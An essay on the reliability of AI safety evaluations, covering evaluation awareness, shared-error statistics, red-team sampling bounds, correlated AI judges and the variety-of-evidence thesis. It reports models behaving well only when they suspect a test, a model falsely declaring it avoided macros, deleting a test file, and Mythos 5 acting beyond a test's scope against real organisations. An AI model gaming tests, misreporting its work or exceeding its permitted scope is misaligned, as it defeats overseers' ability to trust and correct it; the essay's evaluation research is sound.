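Research tasks and red-teaming measure what a model can do. Alignment tests measure what it chooses to do, such as whether it deceives users or resists being shut down when it has the chance. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In an alignment test, the model may suspect that it is being tested, and making the test harder would not fix this problem. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model with bad goals that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

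This could let a dangerous model pass many tests together, however different they look. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout. If it doesn't, each test independently has a 30% chance of missing it. A single test then misses 44% of dangerous models. Evaluators start from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and safe models again always pass. The table compares these tests with ones that also miss 44% of dangerous models each, but independently of one another.

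| Clear results so far | Chance of danger if the tests err separately | Chance of danger if awareness is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.2% |

After the third test almost nothing changes, because nearly all the dangerous models still unnoticed are ones that recognise tests. (Formal models of shared reliability treat the same problem more generally.)

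Awareness doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was wrong. If a model misread what the tests were for, a whole suite could therefore give false flags together. Evaluators also can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests.

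One newer model does seem to behave differently when simply told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that one model could recognise without behaving differently could give misleading results for the next model, even if the test stayed the same.

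### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested during automated audits, which put the model in simulated situations where it might misbehave. Researchers first removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given point into a short text description, to look for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

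The researchers found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no sign. More than a quarter of the separate conversations had some unspoken awareness, while 71.3% had none. As a control, the researchers looked at 465 coding sessions from ordinary use inside Anthropic. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed awareness, so the tool doesn't flag it indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common when more is at stake.

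Unspoken awareness was particularly common when the model faced being shut down, when it had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes setting, and when it came across unethical or dangerous information during an ordinary task. This is worrying because these are some of the tests most relevant to catastrophe. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and the others, which is mildly reassuring.

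In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. It wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the sale were real, while the verbaliser's description read "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The refusal is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because a badly behaved model that suspected a test might also refuse, whereas a well-behaved model would refuse either way.

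Figures for later models are higher, but they measure something else. Anthropic now has an AI judge score whether a model's awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of the direction or size of the changes. Evaluators need that information because a model's suspicion that it is being tested harms the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour.

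Anthropic did look for the effect in an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers damped three patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they also damped random patterns. Damping the three patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited, and the model still misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6.

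This is good evidence for Anthropic's side, and it is more useful than another batch of clear results would have been because it bears directly on the shared cause. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers could damp the patterns only to roughly the point where the model's writing stopped being normal, and some awareness may have remained. If it did, the small effect on deception could mean either that awareness hardly matters there or that enough remained to influence the model's behaviour.

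### Anthropic's August argument and METR's verdict

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses its alignment evidence in a more elaborate argument. The argument concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company had not released. One of the report's main claims is that these models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously bad goals that nobody has noticed and that would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The report gives four reasons for this claim, and evaluation awareness would weaken them to different degrees.

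| Support for the claim | How unlikely it makes such misalignment | Would evaluation awareness weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Yes, if those models also recognised their tests |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely | Less, though a trained model could hide its behaviour too |
| The particular training used for these models | Somewhat unlikely | Only where the argument relies on how models behaved when tested |
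| The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Yes, directly |

Anthropic's overall verdict of "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four arguments behind it. Combining arguments can justify a stronger verdict, but only to the extent that they could fail for separate reasons. The two that Anthropic rates highest could both fail because models recognise tests. All four also rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving traces, finding no traces is evidence that it hasn't done so.

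Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than accumulate clear results. It uses arguments about training as well as tests, words each modestly, and includes among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". It separately argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from many kinds of misalignment.

The measured rates also support its case. The invented example assumed a model that recognises every test, and nothing in the Mythos Preview data looks like that. Most conversations showed no unspoken awareness of being tested, so a model with bad goals throughout would have had many chances to reveal them. I don't find this reassuring for the shutdown and high-autonomy scenarios, where awareness was more common, or for bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

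In October, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

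This verdict makes the case for safety depend more on evidence about what the models can do, but the tests that provide this evidence have saturated. Four months earlier, METR's hardest tasks had failed to put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities. A safety case based on limited ability needs tests that current models fail and a sufficiently able model would pass, and both METR and Anthropic have too few of them.

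A UK AI Security Institute test of Mythos 5's hacking skills also produced unwelcome evidence about its conduct. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Repeating the scenario unchanged would not settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour, but reducing the model's awareness of being tested might.

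### Evidence that awareness would not spoil

Internal measurements may add to behavioural tests, because a model that behaves well only to pass a test may still differ internally from one that would behave well anyway. Anthropic gives an example from the training of Mythos Preview. The model was asked to do a task without using macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused line to its script declaring that it had not. The model wrote nothing about fooling a checker, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its internal activations mentioned it.

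These tools have their own faults. Anthropic built a second detector of test awareness, which compares the model's internal activity on prompts that mention a test with its activity on prompts that don't. This detector was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. In another training case, where the model deleted a file of tests, the verbaliser picked up concern about grading that a different internal method did not find. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and blame the other method. That may be right, but nobody can say how often each tool is wrong without an independent way to know what the model was representing.

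Records of real use avoid the problem more directly, because the model is not being tested and, according to the coding evidence, rarely suspects that it is. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so a model that would misbehave only when it had that chance could keep a clean record for years.

Searches of test records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same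 four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided. But if Claude models tend to excuse the same conduct, the reviewer could have overlooked incidents for the same reason that the model under review caused them.

The third candidate is a deliberately misaligned test model. Researchers train a model to have a hidden bad goal, give it to evaluators who don't know the goal, and see whether the usual tests find it. Unlike the other methods, this gives a direct estimate of how often the tests clear a dangerous model. Anthropic's February and August reports both draw on work with such models. In the August report, the company argues that the bad behaviour it trained into models was not subtle and would have been easy to detect.

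However, a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. If a test model never learned to recognise evaluations, it would also lack the fault that worries evaluators, and the estimated miss rate would be too low. Developers could partly address this by training some test models to behave well whenever they suspect a test, then checking whether internal measurements still detect them. This would test both the internal tools and the alignment suite, but it would not show how common such models are in ordinary training.

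Of the three, I would put that combined experiment first, because it could show whether a clear result from the internal tools is good evidence about a model that hides. In the invented example, suppose internal tools that catch three quarters of the models that recognise every test also gave a clear result. The chance that a dangerous model had escaped detection by every method would fall from 20% to 5%. The chance of danger after ten clear alignment tests would then fall from 2.2% to about 0.6%, whereas running an eleventh alignment test instead would leave it at 2.2%.

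## Red-team trials: how much more of the same test can show

Even when a model doesn't recognise its tests, results that show no danger can mislead because evaluators made too few attempts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. More attempts can reveal this rare compliance.

### What a few attempts miss

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

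An automatic grader judged these answers, and its mistakes could add up over so many attempts. If it misjudged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, even a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the grader errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared 5 answers with 150 answers to each of 5,694 safety prompts. With more answers, the unsafe share of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate how often the model fails, but far too few to identify many of the prompts on which it can fail.

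Longer tasks are noisy too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, so a gain of two or three points may be luck.

All of this is sampling error, which comes from seeing only some of the attempts that evaluators could have made and shrinks as they make more. Built-in error comes from the test itself, such as a grader that overlooks one kind of harm or a tool that doesn't work, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it. Medical researchers make the same distinction. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and also how thoroughly they looked for harms, which recruiting more patients doesn't improve.

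*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of variation in test results: asking a model the same question again, and the choice of questions. Rerunning the test reduces only the variation from repeated asking, so reducing the rest takes new questions. When comparing two models, Wang usually found more variation from repeated asking than from the choice of questions, so reruns are often worth the money.

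Scores can be consistent even when the agent's behavior is not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that gave the same score to quite different runs, so the close agreement showed only that the scorer was stable.

### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts to get harmful help and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher failure rate, 300 attempts without a success would happen less than 5% of the time, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When the number of attempts n is reasonably large, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule when a trial never observed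 the side effect in question.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, each has the same chance of failure, evaluators fixed the number of attempts in advance, and the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2%. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of attempts can bound how often that kind occurs. The result applies to real use only if the attempts resemble real use.

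Developers seldom fix the number of attempts in advance; they look at the results as they test and decide whether to continue. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next attempt will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid no matter when the developer stops. Its basic form requires independent attempts drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use, but an extension allows for a known difference between the two mixes.

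### When the attempts come in groups

Red-teamers often write a few attack templates and reword each one many times. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten groups of 30 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. (At 0, attempts in a group are no more alike than attempts in different groups. At 1, a whole group fails or none of it does.) The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation:

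300 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 300 / 9.7 ≈ 31

With 31 attempts instead of 300, the rule of three gives a bound near 10%.

The correction assumes equal, independent groups with the same correlation within each, and it comes from a formula for the precision of an average. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that putting the reduced number into a bound like this one gives only a rough guide, because the answer depends on how failures are spread among the groups.

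| Pattern of failures in ten groups of 30 | 95% bound after no failures |
|---|---|
| All 300 attempts independent | 1.0% |
| Correlation 0.3, with failure rates that vary smoothly between groups (a beta-binomial model) | 4.5% |
| Correlation 0.3, with all the failures in about a quarter of groups | 9.5% |
| Each group fails or succeeds as a block | 26% |

So the figure near 10% is close to the worst case for this correlation. Planning with it is sensible if evaluators don't know the pattern. Red-teaming could easily produce the bad pattern, since a model may resist most templates completely and fail often on a few.

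Making ten times as many attempts with the same ten templates would raise the effective number only from 31 to 33. Adding ten new templates, with 30 attempts each, would raise it to 62.

Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a clean result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a margin of error that allows for grouped questions, calculated from how scores vary together within a group. If every attempt comes out clean, the scores don't vary and the formula gives a margin of zero. Evaluators would have to take the correlation from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or state it as an assumption.

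Other assumptions are just as hard to test by repetition. Phuong and colleagues (2024) split a dangerous task into four milestones and started a Gemini 1.0 model ten times from a prepared position at each. All 40 runs failed. From these results, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts the model could make in real use with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. More runs from prepared positions would raise both numbers but could not show which one applies.

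### From attempts to whole tests

A similar formula applies to whole tests. If k tests have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance of one test. Independent tests would reach the same precision with a smaller number, called the effective number of tests:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Tests | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
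|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten tests count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand still count as less than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described this effect in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that when estimates have related errors, the upper limits on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low".

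Researchers have measured such correlations among AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labeled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges on two datasets, which limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of about two independent judges.

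Stronger judges may share more of their errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten open-weight judges counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4, even though they came from different companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI). All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

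The effective number measures precision and should not be used to score a panel. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%).

The effective number of tests can't replace the conditional likelihood ratio. Suppose ten danger evaluations each miss 30% of dangerous models, and the correlation between any two tests' misses is 0.5. The effective number is then 1.8, but the share of dangerous models that all ten miss depends on why the misses are correlated. If some models are harder to catch than others, along a smooth scale, that share is about 7%. If a single fault sometimes makes every test miss, and the misses are otherwise independent, it is about 18%. The judges' errors could be measured only because people had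 supplied the right answers. Danger evaluations have no such answer key, so even the correlation is a guess.

### Kaur's ceiling on a clean result

Kaur asks how far a clean red-team result could move someone's belief, before anyone runs the test. The model compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, each attempt causes harm with probability p. Under acceptable risk, the probability is lower, and in most of Kaur's examples it is half of p. If n independent attempts cause no harm, the likelihood ratio is:

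((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

No result is more reassuring than zero failures, so this ratio, calculated for the largest number of trials evaluators can run, limits how much reassurance the test can provide. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise that limit.

A clean result is much weaker evidence against rare harms than against common ones. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If elevated risk means a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on that many prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which would lower a 10% chance of elevated risk to 0.8%. If it means a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 7.9%.

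| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clear attempts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Clear attempts needed to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

With a budget of 100,000 attempts, evaluators can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for any weapons risk this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular risk is this rare.

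Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At 520 prompts, this is true when the harm rate is above 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, even a single failure is evidence of acceptable risk in Kaur's statistical model, because an AI model with elevated risk would have failed more often. The comparison applies to harms that people tolerate at some low rate. If the question is whether an AI model can design a weapon at all, one reproduced success is nearly conclusive, and Kaur treats that case separately.

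How much skilled red-teaming can show depends less on the number of attempts than on how differently dangerous and safe models respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign gets harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together would be weaker evidence than that one. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators need a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that almost no developer reports how often its red-teamers succeed against one.

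Evaluators must also choose the right unit to count. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made only one independent attempt. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 counts prompts instead of responses. It reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful one.

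Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than the combined ceilings of its evidence allow. The paper's largest gap is that it gives no method for combining ceilings from different kinds of evidence, such as red-teaming, human studies and examinations of a model's internal workings. Without such a method, the ceiling can show that one test is too small, but not how much a second test would add.

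### When to buy a repeat

Noisy grading is a good reason to grade answers more than once. If three graders each make independent mistakes on 20% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong on only 10.4%. A 20% error rate is realistic, since Broadwater and Broadwater's automatic grader disagreed with a human on 20% of a sample of 200 answers. Running the same AI grader three times would remove much less of the error if it misreads the same answers each time, and the judge studies suggest that adding a second company's model may not help much either. Having a human grade a sample would be a better check.

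Finding rare failures by repeated testing takes many attempts, but other methods can find or predict them with fewer. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the first five answers to each prompt to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The tenth of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change mathematically. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the highest failure probabilities in a small test to forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many requests.

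When evaluators suspect a fault in a test, they should repeat it with the suspected part changed and everything else the same. Repeating OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench runs under the same settings would have given similar wrong scores. Rerunning Anthropic's RNA task with the larger budget that outside reviewers wanted would be useful.

Finally, a repeat can check someone else's result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-team findings can depend heavily on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A second team that follows the first team's written method can reveal mistakes, luck or selective reporting, if it works without seeing the earlier attempts. If the method is in doubt, the second team should get the same goal and choose its own way of attacking the model.

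## Two favourable reports under four patterns of shared error

A second red team can differ from the first by using its own tools and methods, or by testing something else about the model. Philosophers of science have studied both kinds of difference in work on the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence does. The thesis fails in some mathematical models, and a suite of danger evaluations could meet the conditions under which it fails.

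### How an obvious principle acquired exceptions

The thesis has many defenders. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, cites discussions going back to Keynes in 1921 and quotes the philosopher John Earman, who called it a "truism of scientific methodology". Earman and others explained that each repeat of an old test adds less because the earlier results had already made the new one likely. Paul Horwich connected variety with how strongly evidence counts against rival hypotheses, which is close to choosing awareness tests by the explanations they would rule out.

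These accounts mostly took the evidence at face value. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) considered instruments that may be faulty. They treated a faulty instrument as a randomiser, which gives a favourable report with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. To their surprise, two favourable reports from one instrument sometimes supported the hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments.

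Suppose a danger evaluation has a 30% chance of a working set-up, which always gives the right answer, and a 70% chance of a faulty one, which clears 20% of models at random. Two clear results then have a likelihood ratio of 0.085 if they share a set-up and 0.10 if they come from separate set-ups, so the shared set-up gives slightly stronger evidence of safety. A faulty set-up would clear the model twice only 4% of the time, so two clear results from one set-up are a good sign that it works. When faulty set-ups give random results like this, separate set-ups do better only if the chance that a set-up is faulty, multiplied by the chance that a faulty set-up fails to clear a model, is below one half. Here the product is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

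Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faults in real research seldom behave like this. If an economist calculates a correlation twice from the same misleading data, they will get the same answer both times. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown fault, and an exact repeat with the same result would not have reassured them. A second group, ICARUS, could help because it used a different detector, although it shared OPERA's neutrino beam.

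Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that always gives the same answer. In the example above, two clear results from one set-up then have a ratio of 0.32, no better than a single clear result, while two from separate set-ups still have a ratio of 0.10. With this change, two fully separate sources always give stronger evidence than one shared source.

Many faults in danger evaluations, such as a broken tool, also stay the same from one run to the next. A grader's unrelated mistakes are more like a randomiser's errors.

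### Sharing a source and sharing an aspect

Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the stuck source and added a second kind of variety. Two reports can share a source, so that one fault would spoil both. They can also share an aspect, which is a testable consequence of the hypothesis. An aspect can hold even if the hypothesis is false, and fail even if the hypothesis is true.

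For a danger evaluation, the source is everything that determines whether the result is correct, including the model version, the tools it gets, the effort put into drawing out its abilities, and the grader. If the hypothesis is that a model is safe, meaning that it couldn't help a novice make a known virus, one aspect is that it can't troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and another is that it can't design DNA orders that evade screening. A clear result is a report that the aspect being tested holds.

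| Structure | What the two tests share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Source and aspect | One team runs two troubleshooting tests on the same set-up |
| B | Aspect only | Two teams with separate set-ups each run a troubleshooting test |
| C | Source only | One team tests troubleshooting and screening evasion on the same set-up |
| D | Neither | One team tests troubleshooting and another, with a separate set-up, tests screening evasion |

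Reports from different teams can still share a source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may supply much less independent information than you would expect from three separate messages. Teams that have never met could also share a source of error if the model they evaluate recognises tests.

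### The four likelihood ratios

The model needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that an aspect holds if the model is safe.
- q is the probability that it holds if the model is dangerous, which must be lower than p.
- r is the probability that a source is reliable, in which case it always reports the aspect correctly.
- α is the probability that an unreliable source is stuck on clear. Otherwise it is stuck on flag.

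A source is therefore stuck on clear with probability b = α(1 − r). In structure A, a safe model gets two clear results if the source is reliable and the aspect holds (probability pr) or if the source is stuck on clear (probability b), for a total of pr + b. For a dangerous model, q replaces p, so the total is qr + b. The likelihood ratio is the dangerous model's total divided by the safe model's, or (qr + b)/(pr + b).

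Structure C differs only in that a reliable source gives two clear results when both aspects hold, so p² and q² replace p and q. In structure B, the aspect must hold unless both sources are stuck on clear, which has probability b². The two reports in structure D are unrelated, so its ratio is the square of the ratio for one report.

The table works out two settings, both with r = 0.7 and α = 0.5, which makes b equal to 0.15.

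| Structure | Likelihood ratio of two clear results | p = 0.8, q = 0.2 | p = 0.5, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (qr + b) / (pr + b) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| B | (q(r² + 2rb) + b²) / (p(r² + 2rb) + b²) | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| C | (q²r + b) / (p²r + b) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| D | ((qr + b) / (pr + b))² | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the first setting, both kinds of variety help. If evaluators start with a 10% chance of danger, two favourable reports lower it to 4.3% in structure A, 3.0% in B, 3.2% in C and 1.8% in D.

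In the second setting, because of the shared source, structure C gives weaker evidence of safety than structure A (a ratio of 0.48 against 0.44), even though C tests two aspects and A tests only one.

### Why the second clear result can count against safety

In structure A the second result has to match the first, because the same source is reporting on the same aspect. Its ratio of 0.44 is therefore the ratio for one clear result. Structure C has the same ratio after one clear result, so the second must have made the ratio worse.

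Before any test, there is a 15% chance that the source is stuck on clear. In the second setting, where the chance of danger again starts at 10%, the first clear result raises the chance of a stuck source to 32%. The evaluators then use the same source to test a different aspect. If the source works and the model is safe, this second test comes back clear only half the time, but a stuck source always reports clear. A second clear result therefore raises the chance of a stuck source to 49%, which gives the evaluators good reason to doubt the first result too.

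After one clear result, a dangerous model gets a second one 71% of the time and a safe model 65% of the time. The dangerous model's rate is higher because its first clear result probably came from the source being stuck. The second clear result has a conditional likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it raises the estimated chance of danger from 4.7% to 5.1%.

A flag on the second test would have lowered the estimate to 3.8%, making the mixed result better evidence of safety than two clear results. The flag would prove that the source isn't stuck on clear, so the first clear result must have been genuine. A genuine clear result is five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, while a genuine flag is only 1.8 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so the clear result outweighs the flag.

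This result depends on treating each source as either perfect or completely stuck, and on an aspect that half of safe models lack, so it is not a general reason for evaluators to welcome flags. The second condition is fairly common, however. Rule-out tests such as those Anthropic used for automated research meet it, with a low q and often a modest p. As safe models improve and start passing these tests, p falls further. With p at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, structure A gives 0.76 and structure C gives 0.88.

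### The comparisons that always favour variety

Claveau and Grenier prove that separate sources are always better in this model, whether the two tests share an aspect (B beats A) or not (D beats C). Changing both the source and the aspect is also always better (D beats A), because D's ratio is A's ratio squared, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. B beats A because using separate sources lowers the chance that both clear results are worthless from b, which is 15% here, to b², or about 2%.

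Changing only the aspect has no such guarantee. With a shared source, the change strengthens the case for safety only if

rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0

The second term can be negative only if p + q is less than 1. In the first setting p + q is 1, so the condition holds. In the second, the left side is 0.035 − 0.06 = −0.025. If safe models always gave clear results, as in the earlier example about models that recognise tests, p would be 1 and this reversal could not happen.

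Separate sources make the reversal less common but do not rule it out. The condition for D to beat B is

(r² + 2rb)pq + b²(p + q − 1) > 0

Here b is squared, so a stuck source usually matters less. But suppose p and q are 60% and 1%, the shares of safe and dangerous models that failed the research task in the earlier discussion of saturation. With r and α unchanged, B gives 0.067 and D gives 0.076. Both are strong evidence of safety, but the evidence from testing the same aspect twice is slightly stronger.

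Across all the allowed values of p, q, r and α, changing the aspect weakens the evidence in 28% of cases with a shared source and 18% with separate ones. These percentages are shares of the possible combinations of values and don't measure how often real tests have those values. Some of these cases involve sources that people would trust. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. One favourable report raises that probability to 79%, and a second, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%.

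The thesis does not rank B and C, since each has a kind of variety that the other lacks. In the first setting they are close, and the better choice depends on how much evaluators trust the source. A second source is better below a reliability of about 73%, and a second aspect is better above it. At 95% the difference is large (0.10 for C, 0.25 for B). In the second setting, the threshold is about 91%.

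### Sources that are biased but not stuck

Real sources are rarely perfect or completely stuck. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* (Osimani and Landes, 2022) summarises a model in which a reliable source makes random errors, and a biased source leans towards favourable reports but still responds to the truth. Osimani and Landes have in mind drug studies paid for by the manufacturer.

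In the worked example, a reliable study gives a favourable report on 95% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21. A biased study gives a favourable report on every true hypothesis. If it also gives one on fewer than 21% of false hypotheses, two favourable reports from the same set-up are stronger evidence than one from each of two set-ups. Which pair is stronger doesn't depend on how likely the study is to be biased.

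The example damages the thesis less than it first appears to. The paper's model requires a biased study to give more false favourable reports than a reliable one, so the biased study's rate of such reports must be above 20%. Repeating the same set-up is then better only within a range about one percentage point wide, and even there the two options hardly differ. Within that range, a favourable report from the "biased" study is slightly better evidence than one from the reliable study, because the biased study never misses a true hypothesis.

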